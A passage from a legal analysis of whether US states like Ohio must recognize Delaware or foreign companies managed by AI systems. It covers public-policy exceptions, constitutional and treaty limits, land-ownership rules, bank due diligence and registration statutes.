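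The two Western cases do not fit this explanation perfectly. The Kansas court did not mention anyone its decision protected, and it admitted that the railroad company had done the state much good. It objected to Pennsylvania's attempt to legislate for other states, which few courts would now regard as a problem in itself.

### Does declaring an appointment void show a fundamental policy?

Section 1357.04 of Ohio's House Bill 469 would make the appointment of an AI manager void, meaning it would have no legal effect whatever the parties wanted. If the bill became law, its supporters could argue that the legislature had chosen the strongest civil sanction available, rather than imposing a fine or making the human owners liable for the AI system's decisions.

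Ohio's marriage law gives that argument some support. In *Mazzolini v. Mazzolini* (1958), two first cousins had married in Massachusetts, where such marriages were lawful, although Ohio did not permit them. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the marriage, partly because no Ohio statute expressly declared such a marriage void. A judge could infer that such a declaration would have mattered, and section 1357.04 contains one.

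Legislatures declare many things void, such as oral contracts for the sale of land in some states or shares that a board never properly approved, for reasons that have little to do with fundamental principle. Goldman's report distinguishes rules that people cannot set aside by agreement within a legal system from a smaller group important enough to exclude foreign law. Only the smaller group expresses a state's basic political, economic, social or moral ideas. The word "void" shows that a rule is mandatory at home, but a court needs further evidence to place the rule in the smaller group.

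A legislature can show that a rule is fundamental by expressly addressing foreign cases. Several American states once had marriage evasion statutes, which voided the marriages of residents who went elsewhere to avoid a prohibition at home. House Bill 469 has no comparable provision for companies. Its definition of AI also makes the rule harder to treat as fundamental, because a rule broad enough to cover spellcheck is unlikely to express a deep moral conviction about software.

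A ban on AI managers would also be new, which counts against it because Cardozo referred to deep-rooted traditions. Its defenders could reply that it protects an older tradition that a human being is ultimately responsible for a company's conduct. But that tradition has limits, since many states let one company manage another and don't hold shareholders liable for the company's debts. A court could sensibly treat human responsibility as the fundamental principle and the ban as one means of serving it. It would then look for a responsible human and have less reason to care whether the manager is an AI.

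### The AI-managed company

The argument for refusing to recognize the AI-managed company is strongest if Ohio residents own its member, the warehouse is in Columbus and those owners chose Delaware only to avoid the Ohio ban. The connection with the forum would then be close and the evasion obvious. If courts allowed this, anyone with legal advice could avoid the ban. *Myatt* supports a court that refuses to allow it, and under *Yount* the court can find a policy in the state's legislation as a whole.

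The company has the stronger argument on whether the court should recognize its existence. It has a human-owned member that can dismiss the AI agent or close the business, and any Ohio company may pursue the same activity. Creditors can sue the company, and under Delaware's draft they can also enforce the member's duty to keep it capitalized. If the forum still objects to the manager, the court can refuse to accept the agent's authority in the case before it. A landlord who had relied on the agent's signature would have a good argument against even that refusal, because the ban is meant to make someone answerable and the company would be using it to escape a lease.

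Denying that the company exists could also undermine Ohio's own policy, because a visitor injured in the warehouse might then have to prove that the member or the developer was personally at fault.

### The ownerless company

Ohio would have a stronger objection to the ownerless company, because no human can replace its AI system or shares in its profits or losses. The objection also rests on principles older than any statute on AI. Common-law courts have long distrusted arrangements that tie up property indefinitely, and English judges have generally refused to enforce a private trust with no human beneficiary, because nobody could ask a court to enforce it. A company that accumulates warehouses forever under the control of its own software raises a similar concern.

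Those traditions have weakened. Many American states now permit trusts that last for centuries or have no end date, and some allow trusts that serve a purpose and have no beneficiary. Charities and foundations also have no owners, so the problem with an ownerless company is that no one must answer to a court. The state of formation would meet most of this objection if it required a human supervisor with real powers, even if the company still had no owner.

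A court could still rule for the company in a particular case. A bank that refused to return the company's deposit would be in Earle's position, and upholding the refusal would give the bank a windfall without protecting the public. The case is different if the company asks a court to enforce an eviction, or if creditors show that the founder moved assets into the company shortly before withdrawing. Such a transfer combines evasion with harm to the people the law protects, as in the Oklahoma and Düsseldorf cases.

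## Constitutional and treaty limits on refusing recognition

An American court that wants to refuse recognition to a foreign company must also comply with the federal Constitution, US treaties and federal statutes. None of these mentions companies run by AI systems, and their drafters and the courts applying them had human-run businesses in mind. These laws still leave Ohio less freedom to refuse recognition than the old comity cases suggest.

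### A company is not a citizen

Article IV of the Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the privileges and immunities of citizens in the other states. A woman from Delaware can therefore trade, buy property and sue in Ohio on much the same terms as an Ohioan. A Delaware company cannot use this clause, because the Supreme Court held in Paul v. Virginia (1869), a dispute over fire insurance, that corporations are not citizens under it.

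Virginia required insurers from other states to deposit bonds to get a license. Samuel Paul, an agent for several New York insurers, sold a policy without a license, and a Virginia court fined him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). Justice Field wrote that only human beings are citizens under Article IV and that a corporate charter is a special privilege. If New Yorkers had a right to use their charters in Virginia, he reasoned, New York would be legislating for Virginia, which could no longer limit the number of companies operating there.

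The AI-managed company also could not rely on the citizenship of its human members. Field repeated Taney's reasoning from the *Earle* case that members who claimed a citizen's rights for their company would also have to accept a citizen's liabilities, including personal responsibility for its debts.

Field also wrote that states may "exclude the foreign corporation entirely" or admit it on whatever terms they think proper. On its own, that sentence would settle the matter for Ohio. According to Open Casebook's *Paul v. Virginia*, the ruling on citizenship was still good law in 2019, although the Court had overruled a separate holding that insurance is not commerce. The Court has since used other constitutional clauses to limit what a state may do to a foreign company.

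### Closing the courts to interstate trade

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from it a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has not acted.

This limit protected a company in *Allenberg Cotton v. Pittman* (1974). In January 1971 Allenberg, a cotton merchant in Memphis, Tennessee, agreed to buy that year's crop from Pittman, a Mississippi farmer. Prices rose, and Allenberg sued, alleging that Pittman had refused to deliver. Mississippi's highest court dismissed the case because Allenberg had never obtained the certificate the state required of foreign corporations doing business there. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that Mississippi could not refuse to enforce contracts made for interstate or foreign commerce.

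The ruling depended on how little Allenberg did in Mississippi. It had no office or warehouse there, and it found farmers through an independent broker. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case in which New Jersey could require a drug company to register. That company had an office in New Jersey with 18 salaried employees.

If the AI-managed company sold software from Delaware to a customer in Cleveland who refused to pay, it would be in much the same position as Allenberg. Renting out its warehouse in Columbus is local business, so Ohio could require the company to register before suing a tenant. The bank account is part of interstate trade if it collects payments from customers in several states, but probably not if it holds only the rent from the warehouse.

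Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the burden of such a law should be judged by what it takes to comply, which in Mississippi was some paperwork and a fee of $20 to $500. This reasoning would be of little help to a state that required companies to have a human manager in order to register, because an AIC could not comply and remain an AIC.

A company that Ohio's courts turned away could not simply sue in a federal court in Ohio instead. In *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that if a state closes its courts to an unregistered company, a federal court there must also turn the company away if the court's only basis for jurisdiction is that the parties come from different states.

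### Discrimination and conditions on entry

The U.S. Supreme Court has long treated companies as persons, though not as citizens, under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every person the equal protection of the laws. *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985) concerned an Alabama tax on insurance premiums. Alabama companies paid 1 percent, while companies from outside the state generally paid 3 percent on life insurance and 4 percent on other kinds. They could reduce their rate by investing in Alabama, but never to 1 percent. The Court held, five to four, that a state may not favor its own companies just by making it more expensive for outside companies to compete.

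The Court repeated a rule it had adopted four years earlier, that a state may not burden foreign companies more heavily than local ones unless the difference is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The Court introduced the rule with the words "whatever the extent of a State's authority to exclude", so it did not decide whether a state may keep a foreign company out altogether.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar "any" legal entity from having AI managers, so a Delaware company could not claim that it was treated differently from an Ohio one. If Ohio created its own version of the AIC and refused to admit Delaware's, it would need a reason other than protecting its own companies, such as a higher capital requirement. The case would also be closer if Ohio tolerated human directors who approved whatever an AI system proposed and turned away only foreign companies that were open about their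 AI managers. But a court applying this lenient test would probably accept that a human director at least gives an injured person someone to sue.

The U.S. Constitution limits the conditions a state can impose when it admits a company. In *Terral v. Burke Construction* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that revoked the license of any foreign company that took a dispute to federal court, because the law penalized companies for using a constitutional right. But in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Court let Pennsylvania require registered companies to accept lawsuits there over events anywhere in the world. A requirement that a company have a human manager looks lawful by comparison, because nobody has established a constitutional right to appoint an AI system as manager.

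### Regulating beyond the border

The AI-managed company could also object that it appointed its manager in Delaware, where Ohio has no authority. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) considerably weakened this objection.

California banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. Pork producers estimated that compliance would raise production costs on the farm by 9.2 percent. They asked the Supreme Court for an almost automatic rule against state laws whose practical effect is to control business in other states. The Court refused. According to the opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, such a rule would threaten many ordinary laws, because state taxes, environmental rules and liability rules all influence what people do elsewhere. The four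 Justices who dissented in part agreed on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) treats the rejection of that rule as the main way the decision narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine.

The doctrine still centers on discrimination against out-of-state business. A ban that applies equally to Ohio and Delaware companies does not discriminate, so it is much easier to defend than one aimed at foreign companies. Four Justices added that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their "methods of operation". Having software make a company's decisions seems to be such a method.

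Even-handed laws can still be challenged after *Ross*. Six Justices would let a court strike one down if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits, and five thought that the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The company could argue that its burden is worse than theirs, because a farmer can keep a separate herd for California, but a company cannot easily have an AI manager in Delaware and a human one for its warehouse in Columbus. Ohio would answer that the company could put the warehouse into a subsidiary with a human manager. That is a good answer unless the ban also reaches parent companies.

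### Does the Constitution require the internal affairs doctrine?

If the Constitution required Ohio to let Delaware law govern a Delaware company's internal affairs, Ohio could not reject the company's manager, even under a ban that treated Ohio and out-of-state companies alike. *Dormancy and Delaware* identifies two takeover cases from the 1980s as the Supreme Court's only substantive discussions of the internal affairs doctrine.

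In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a Delaware corporation had offered to buy the shares of Chicago Rivet, an Illinois company. Illinois regulated such offers for its own companies and for certain others in which Illinois residents held at least 10 percent of the shares. The state defended the law as a regulation of internal affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sale of shares to an outsider is not an internal affair, and that Illinois had no interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies formed elsewhere. It struck down the law because the burden on interstate offers outweighed the local benefit.

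In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that applied only to companies incorporated in Indiana with a substantial number of shareholders there. It observed that a single jurisdiction, traditionally the state of incorporation, governs a corporation, and that this helps investors.

Illinois therefore lost partly because its law regulated other states' companies, while Indiana won partly because it had regulated only its own. The AI-managed company would also rely on a warning in *CTS* about laws that expose a business to inconsistent demands from different states. Delaware's draft and Ohio's bill clearly conflict in this way over AI managers, but Ohio could reply that the founder created the conflict by choosing an AIC when an ordinary LLC was available.

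Neither decision held that the Constitution prevents a state from regulating the management of a company incorporated elsewhere. New York's highest court evidently doesn't think it does, since under *Eccles* a party can displace the law of the place of incorporation by showing that the place has minimal interest in the issue and New York has a dominant one.

*Dormancy and Delaware* argues that the Illinois law might survive today because it did not discriminate. It concludes that a California law that required directors of companies headquartered there to have certain job qualifications or education would probably be constitutional. A rule that managers must be human is much like such a requirement. The argument is a prediction, since *Ross* concerned pork and did not overrule *MITE*, and the Court may be reluctant to unsettle two million Delaware entities. But a company that relied on the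 doctrine as constitutional law would need the Court to adopt a position it has so far declined to take.

### Another state's statutes and judgments

Justice Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that laws like California's may raise questions under other parts of the Constitution. According to the Federalist Society, he mentioned the Full Faith and Credit Clause and the Privileges and Immunities Clause, though companies cannot invoke the latter under *Paul*. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* observes that both clauses have at times helped define the limits of a state's authority but at other times have been largely forgotten.

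The Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to respect the public acts, records and judicial proceedings of the others. A statute is a public act, so the clause bears on whether Ohio must follow Delaware's company law. The Supreme Court has held that a state does not have to give up its own statute for another state's on a subject it has authority to regulate. In *Pacific Employers v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939), a Massachusetts company sent an employee to California, where he was injured. A Massachusetts statute was written to provide his only remedy, but the Court let California apply its own statute.

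Under *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), a state may apply its own law only if it has significant contacts with the dispute that give it an interest in doing so, so that the choice is neither arbitrary nor unfair. A company's warehouse in Columbus would easily meet this test for Ohio, but one software sale to a customer in Cleveland would be a poor reason for Ohio to decide who manages the seller.

The Court has been stricter with states about what shareholders owe. In *Broderick v. Rosner* (1935), New York's bank regulator sued New Jersey shareholders of a failed New York bank for the extra contributions that New York law required. A New Jersey statute made the suit practically impossible, but the Court ordered New Jersey to hear it. For an AIC, this precedent would mostly help creditors, who could cite it to ask an Ohio court to enforce the member's duty to add capital.

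Judgments have much stronger protection than statutes. *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908) arose from a gamble on cotton prices in Mississippi, where such deals were criminal and the courts would not enforce them. The winner obtained a judgment in Missouri, and the Supreme Court required Mississippi to honor it, even though the Missouri court had misunderstood Mississippi law. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), the Court confirmed that there is no general public-policy exception for another state's judgments.

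A Delaware judgment could bind Ohio even though Delaware's statute on AICs would not, so the warning that keeps an AIC's disputes in the Delaware Court of Chancery is more important than it first appears. Suppose an Ohio dealer sells an AIC defective forklifts, and the AIC's member sues in the Delaware court in the AIC's name and wins $200,000. Ohio would have to enforce the judgment whether or not it approved of the AIC's manager, and it could hardly do so while maintaining that the AIC does not exist.

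Ohio must honor a Delaware judgment against the dealer only if Delaware had jurisdiction over the dealer. If the dealer ignored the lawsuit, it could still argue in Ohio that a warning in the paperwork was not real consent to jurisdiction. If it made that argument in Delaware and lost, it could not raise it again in Ohio. A judgment also binds only the parties and those closely connected with them, so a Delaware ruling that the AIC's AI agent validly holds office would not bind Ohio's attorney general or an injured cyclist who took no part in the case.

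Land is another exception. In *Fall v. Eastin* (1909), a court in Washington State divided a divorcing couple's property and had an official sign a deed to their land in Nebraska when the husband refused to. The Supreme Court held that Nebraska could ignore the deed. A Delaware court could order a seller to transfer the Columbus warehouse, but the order alone would not make the AIC the owner in Ohio's land records.

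### Treaties that promise recognition

The Full Faith and Credit Clause does not cover foreign countries, so an Ohio court enforces an Argentine judgment only under state law or comity, and can usually refuse if the judgment violates public policy. A foreign company may still have rights under a treaty, which overrides conflicting state law.

The clearest promise of recognition is in the 1954 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation between the United States and Germany, which exempts most American companies from Germany's real-seat rule. Under Article XXV(5), companies formed under the law of either country "shall have their juridical status recognized" in the other. The article covers corporations, partnerships and other associations, whether or not they have limited liability or seek profit, and doesn't mention who manages them.

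If Delaware enacted its draft, a German court would therefore have to begin by accepting an AIC as a legal person, even if the AIC ran its only warehouse from Hamburg. German courts have debated whether the company also needs a genuine link with the United States, but the BGH accepts even modest business activity anywhere in the country as a sufficient link. An AIC testing its services in Delaware would probably qualify.

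Recognizing a company's status does not settle who may manage it. The treaty also lets each country's companies engage executives "of their choice" in the other, and an AIC might claim that its choice is an AI agent. American courts have read such clauses more narrowly. In *MacNamara v. Korean Air Lines* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a similar clause in the Korean treaty let an airline prefer its own country's citizens as managers but did not exempt it from general laws against discrimination. A general ban on AI managers would probably survive a treaty challenge for the same reason, and the term "executive personnel" does not naturally describe software.

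A memberless LLC would have a reasonable claim to recognition in Germany as long as Delaware or Virginia still regarded it as a company. It might not qualify as an "association" under the treaty's definition, since an association normally has members. But the definition lists companies separately, and the treaty leaves their formation to the law of the home country.

### An Argentine company in Ohio

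Argentina has no comparable recognition treaty with the United States. Their 1853 commercial treaty protects each country's citizens in trade and in court, but it has no modern recognition clause for companies. The investment treaty they signed in 1991, which took effect in 1994, is more useful.

That treaty defines a company as any organization legally constituted under either country's law. It requires the United States to treat Argentine investors and their investments at least as well as American ones, with exceptions. Ohio's treatment of an Argentine company is compared with its treatment of companies from other American states. An Argentine automated company could therefore complain if Ohio admitted Delaware AICs and rejected it, but not if Ohio rejected both. The United States reserved an exception for ownership of real property, which weakens any claim to the warehouse. The treaty's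 main remedy is arbitration against the United States for compensation, so it would not necessarily give the company access to an Ohio court.

The company could try to claim Germany's better terms, because the investment treaty also requires treatment as favorable as other countries' investors receive. This argument seems weak because that requirement concerns how a state treats investments, while Article XXV(5) concerns whether the investor exists.

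Each government can also deny the treaty's benefits to certain companies, including those that have no substantial business in the country where they were formed and are controlled by nationals of a third country or of the denying country. If Ohioans formed an automated company in Buenos Aires only to run a warehouse in Columbus, the United States could deny it protection. But no national of any country controls an ownerless company, so on a literal reading the United States could not use this ground against one, even if the company did nothing in Argentina. The drafters presumably assumed that somebody always controls a company.

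Older commercial treaties often have a similar clause for companies controlled from third countries, but the clause typically does not cover recognition of legal status or access to the courts. Under such a treaty, a government can withhold commercial privileges from a company without treating it as nonexistent.

An Argentine company without a treaty right still has some constitutional protection. *Allenberg* expressly covers contracts made for foreign commerce, and equal protection extends to foreign companies within a state's jurisdiction. The federal government's control of foreign affairs also limits the states. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon rule that let foreigners inherit only if their own country met certain conditions. Oregon judges had used the rule to criticize communist governments, and the Court found that it intruded into foreign policy.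 A ban on AI managers that names no country carries little risk of being struck down on this ground. It would be more vulnerable if Ohio officials admitted companies only from countries whose AI laws they considered responsible.

### Federal measures on state AI laws

Congress could override state bans on AI personhood or AI managers, but it has not done so. It came closest with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed from a budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that pressure to centralize authority remains.

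The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order by President Trump that led the Justice Department to set up a task force on January 9, 2026, to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, so the task force would have to convince a judge that a ban violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute. If it relied on the Commerce Clause, *Ross* would be as much of an obstacle for the government as for an AIC.

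Several proposals followed in 2026:

- In March the White House published a framework for legislation. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that it does not change the law. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens but to leave laws of general applicability alone.
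- In June two House members released a draft bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that section 121 would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, as Rozen (2026), in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*, notes.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

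The House draft would probably leave bans like Ohio's in place, because a rule about who can manage a company does not regulate how a developer builds a model. The effect of the White House framework is less clear. A ban on AI managers applies only to AI, so it is not a law of general applicability, but whether it imposes an undue burden is debatable. The effect of the Senate draft would depend on how it defined a state AI law. None of these proposals had become law by the November 2026 elections.

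Ohio may soon have nothing for a federal statute to override. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state's AI bills were unlikely to pass before the December deadline. A federal statute could still displace the laws enacted in Utah, Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee, but displacing them would not make an AIC a legal person in those states. It would remove the local policy against AI, and the courts would return to their ordinary rule of deferring to the place of formation.

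### What each company could plead

The AI-managed company's constitutional argument is strongest when it sells across state lines and a customer refuses to pay. *Allenberg* then protects its access to the courts, and Ohio has little interest in who manages the seller. Its arguments are much weaker in the warehouse dispute. The business is local, a ban that applies equally to Ohio companies does not discriminate against outside ones, and the Court has long given states wide power over corporate landholding. In *Asbury Hospital v. Cass County* (1945), for example, it let North Dakota make corporations sell their farmland. In the warehouse dispute, the company would do better to argue that Ohio's statute does not cover it than that the Constitution forbids the statute.

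The ownerless company can make most of the same arguments, but those that depend on its own rights are less secure. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about a federal statute on religious freedom, the Supreme Court explained that the law gives rights to corporations in order to protect the people associated with them. Ohio could argue that a company with no owners or human managers has no such people. The company might reply that it has customers and creditors, though they can usually assert their own rights.

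A memberless LLC may also be unable to bring an ordinary contract claim in federal court. Federal courts can hear a state-law dispute if the parties are citizens of different states, and they treat an LLC as a citizen of every state where its members are citizens. An LLC with no members may therefore have no citizenship. The paired LLCs would not solve this, because each would take its citizenship from the other.

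The ownerless company should therefore prefer arguments that do not depend on who owns or controls it. *Allenberg* protects interstate trade, in which the customer also has a stake. A judgment from another state is stronger, because Ohio courts cannot reopen the case to consider whether the winner has owners. To get one, the company would first need a court outside Ohio with jurisdiction over its opponent. A bank that operates only in Ohio and never agreed to be sued in another state could insist on being sued in Ohio.

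## Rules on land, registration and control that leave recognition intact

The state where land lies decides who may own it, even when the would-be owner is a company governed by another state's law. Courts almost everywhere follow this rule because land cannot move and only local officials can record a new owner in the land register. An Ohio court could therefore accept that the ownerless company exists, let it sue its bank, and still hold that it may not own the warehouse in Columbus.

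A company can buy land in another state only if its home law gives it the power to own land and the state where the land lies allows it to. The draft from the Delaware House of Representatives gives an AIC power to act only within the purpose stated in its public filing. An AIC formed to sell software might therefore lack the power to buy a warehouse, even in a state that allows AI managers.

### Making a company sell its land

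The U.S. Supreme Court's *Asbury Hospital v. Cass County* (1945) shows how far a state can go in restricting corporate ownership of land. Asbury, a nonprofit hospital corporation from Minnesota, had taken over farmland in North Dakota to satisfy a mortgage debt and leased it to farmers. A 1932 ballot measure gave corporations, local and foreign alike, ten years to sell any farmland they did not reasonably need for their business. After that, the county could take the land through a lawsuit, but it had to auction the land within a year and pay the corporation the proceeds, less the costs of sale. The hospital could not find a buyer who would pay as much as the original debt and argued that the state could not force it to sell at a loss.

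The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that a state with power to exclude a foreign corporation can take the lesser step of making it sell its land, even land it acquired lawfully. The Constitution guaranteed the hospital a fair chance to get what the land was worth at the time of sale, but not the return of its investment. The Court also held that the law did not deny equal protection by exempting corporations that dealt in farmland and cooperatives in which farmers made up 75 percent of the members.

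Nobody in the case questioned the hospital's existence, and the law depended on it, since the county had to sue the corporation and then pay it. Ohio could use the same method by giving every company with an AI manager two years to sell its land. The ownerless company would have to give up the warehouse but would keep the money from the sale. In North Dakota, the ten-year limit also kept running when land passed to another corporation, so a corporation could not restart it by selling to an affiliate.

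*Asbury* is weaker authority than it looks because the hospital did not rely on the Commerce Clause, and the Court has since limited the power to exclude foreign companies on which the decision depended. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Corporate Farming & Land Ownership Laws* counts 25 states that limit corporate farming in some way, although many restrict only companies with ties to particular countries. The older laws, in states such as Iowa and Wisconsin, ban corporate farming generally but often exempt family farm corporations. For a corporation to qualify, relatives typically have to own a majority of its voting stock, the shareholders commonly have to be human beings, and at least one family member has to live on the farm.

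No federal court or state appellate court struck down such a law in the twentieth century. But in 2003 a federal appeals court held that South Dakota's law violated the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts struck down Nebraska's law on the same ground in 2006, and part of North Dakota's in 2018. According to a summary by the Minnesota House of Representatives, the courts objected in each case that the law favored local economic interests over people and companies from outside the state.

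Neither test company could be a family farm corporation, because another company owns the AI-managed company and the ownerless company has no shareholders. But the reason these laws failed is useful to a forum drafting a rule on AI. Requiring a company that owns land to have a human manager, wherever that person lives, would be much less risky than requiring a manager who lives in the state.

### Buyers with owners abroad

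Other laws restrict land purchases by foreign people and companies. A Delaware AIC owned by Americans would not count as foreign under these laws, but they are still relevant because they recognize that a company exists while restricting it based on who owns or controls it. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, about 29 states have such laws for farmland. *State-Level Restrictions on Foreign-Owned Farmland Expand Across U.S.* (Burnette, 2026) reports that foreign interests hold around 46 million acres of American farmland.

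Florida's Senate Bill 264, passed in 2023, has especially strict rules for buyers from China. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2025) that people domiciled in China may not acquire real estate in Florida unless they are American citizens or permanent residents, with an exception for one home. The law also covers indirect ownership but exempts very small interests, such as less than 5 percent of any class of stock in a listed company that owns land.

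Texas set its limit much higher. Its Senate Bill 17, in force since September 2025, covers a company if buyers from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia own a majority of it, if it has its headquarters in one of those countries, or if one of their governments controls it.

The courts have said little about whether these laws are constitutional. Texas Public Radio's *Appeals court rejects lawsuit over Texas foreign land-buyers law* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the Texas law because the law did not affect the person who brought it. The trial court had reasoned that the plaintiffs lived in Texas and intended to stay, so they were not domiciled in China. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Chinese Land Purchases Survives Another Challenge* (2025) reports that a judge in another case dismissed two plaintiffs because they did not live in the United States. An AIC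 with a signed contract for a warehouse could probably show more easily that a ban affected it.

The Eleventh Circuit also avoided ruling on Florida's purchase ban, but it refused to block two lesser duties. One requires people the ban covers to register land they already own. The other requires every buyer of Florida real estate, American or not, to sign an affidavit that the purchase complies with the law. On registration, the court reasoned, much as the Supreme Court had in *Asbury*, that if a state may deny land to noncitizens, it may take the lesser step of making them register it. For the power to deny land, it relied on *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), which upheld a Washington law that kept a couple from leasing their farmland to a Japanese farmer. The dissenting judge thought later cases had deprived *Terrace* of its authority. A rule about AI managers would not classify buyers by citizenship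 or ancestry, so a state would not need *Terrace* to defend it.

Arkansas has had less success with its ban on businesses under the control of certain foreign parties acquiring any interest in land. In *Eagle v. Ward* (2024), a federal court stopped the state from enforcing its restrictions against a cryptocurrency mining company owned by an American citizen. KTLO's *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership and crypto mining* (2026) explains that the court thought federal law, including the rules on foreign investment, probably overrode the state's. An appeals court heard the case in January 2026. An AIC could not easily use this argument, because Congress has not created a comparable system for reviewing purchases by AI-run companies.

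Ownership thresholds work badly against the ownerless company because nobody owns a majority of it, or even 5 percent. It would pass a test meant to expose hidden control, unless its headquarters or place of formation brought it within the law. The AI-managed company would have to disclose more, because officials can trace its ownership through its member to human beings.

### The bank account and the trademark

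Unlike a warehouse, a bank account has no obvious location, because it is only the bank's promise to pay. The account agreement usually determines which law governs that promise, but the bank's regulators can still decide which customers it may accept and what it must first find out about them.

When an American bank opens a company's first account, a federal rule on customer due diligence requires it to identify every human being who owns 25 percent or more of the company. The bank must also identify one human being with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. Many ordinary companies have no 25 percent owner to name, but they still have to name someone in charge.

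A rule against money laundering could keep an ownerless company with no human in charge from opening a bank account in the United States, even in a state with no law on AI, because the company would have nobody to name to the bank. The AI-managed company could name the humans who own its member. If it were an AIC, it could perhaps also name the human representative that the Delaware draft requires, although that person acts for the member and does not run the business. The rule is less of an obstacle for an existing account, because a bank that closes the account still owes the company its balance.

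A trademark registration depends on the law of the country or region that grants it. In the United States the main register is federal, so Ohio could close its own, less important register to AI-run companies but could not cancel the company's federal registration. Federal law lets any organization that can sue and be sued apply to register a trademark, though a human has to sign the application. The EU defers even more to the company's home law, because its trademark regulation treats a body as a legal person if the law governing that body lets it hold rights, make contracts and sue. An examiner in either system would have little reason to ask who makes the company's decisions.

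### Two clauses on registration

Under both the Model Business Corporation Act and RULLCA, the model LLC statute, a state may not refuse to register a foreign company "because of any difference" between the company's home law and local law. But registration does not allow the company to "exercise any power" that a local company may not exercise. Both acts also leave a foreign company's internal affairs to its home law.

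Suppose a Delaware AIC applies to register in a state that has adopted RULLCA. The state must first decide whether the AIC is a foreign LLC, which the act defines as an unincorporated entity that would be an LLC if formed locally. An AIC has a member, an operating agreement and limited liability, so it looks much like one. The first clause prohibits the state from rejecting a company over a difference in its home law, which counts against any argument that an AIC does not qualify because no local LLC may have an AI manager.

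If the AIC qualifies, the filing office has to register it. The form has fields for details such as the company's name, home state and registered agent, but none for who makes its decisions. The clerk would probably still notice that an AI controls the company, because the Delaware draft requires its name to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation.

The effect of the second clause depends on whether having an AI manager is a "power". A company's powers are normally things it can do, such as owning land, borrowing money and suing. Who exercises those powers is an internal affair. If every feature of a company's management counted as a power, the second clause would undo most of the first. The better reading is that the AIC can register and keep its manager but can do only what a local LLC can do, so it may not own farmland if local LLCs may not.

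A legislature could get a different result by wording its ban differently. Ohio's bill lists the offices an AI system may not hold, which sounds like a rule on internal organization. Missouri's Senate bill would stop companies from authorizing AI systems to exercise final decision-making authority, and authorizing someone is more naturally a power of the company. If a state enacted a model act alongside Missouri's ban, an AIC could register there, but its AI agent could not make final decisions about the local business. A legislature could also write an exception to the first clause, since a model act binds nobody until a state enacts it, and the state can amend it afterward.

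Both acts also list many things that a foreign company can do without registering, including keeping a bank account and doing business in interstate commerce. A company that fails to register when it should usually cannot sue until it does, but its contracts remain valid and it can defend itself in court. An AIC that sold software into the state and kept its money there might never have to file anything.

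### An agreement with Delaware

Section 8012(c) of the Delaware draft also lets the committee that runs the sandbox make agreements with state, federal or foreign regulators. These agreements may allow Delaware's participants to operate elsewhere and entities authorized elsewhere to take part in Delaware's sandbox. For example, an Ohio regulator could agree to let an AIC run the Columbus warehouse for the length of its test if the AIC pays a deposit, hires a local contact and reports every accident.

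The committee cannot create rights in Ohio on its own, and an Ohio regulator cannot waive an Ohio statute unless Ohio law allows it. So this route would work best if Ohio had no ban yet, or if its ban let the regulator grant exemptions.

Ohio would also want some way to enforce the agreement. Delaware's Secretary of State, as administrator of the sandbox, could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. The grounds include violating Delaware or federal criminal law and acting against the interests of Delaware or its residents, but not breaking Ohio law. But the committee can add grounds by rule, so Ohio could insist on a rule making breach of the agreement a ground for suspension.

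Sharing information could be harder. The draft makes participants' records confidential but lets Delaware agencies, federal agencies and foreign regulators receive them. It does not list regulators from other American states, so read literally, it would let an Argentine regulator see records that an Ohio regulator could not. Ohio could avoid the problem by requiring the AIC to send it the records directly.

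None of this helps an ownerless company formed outside the sandbox. No home regulator supervises it, so Ohio could negotiate only with the company.

### Looking past the place of formation

A control test looks at who owns or directs a company, wherever it was formed. Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak (2026), in *Corporate National Identity*, trace such tests to wartime. In *Daimler v. Continental Tyre* (1916), Continental Tyre, an English company, sued Daimler during the First World War over an unpaid debt. All of Continental Tyre's directors and nearly all of its shareholders were German. English law ordinarily treats a company as English if it was formed in England, but the House of Lords held that control could make this one an enemy under the law on trading with the enemy.

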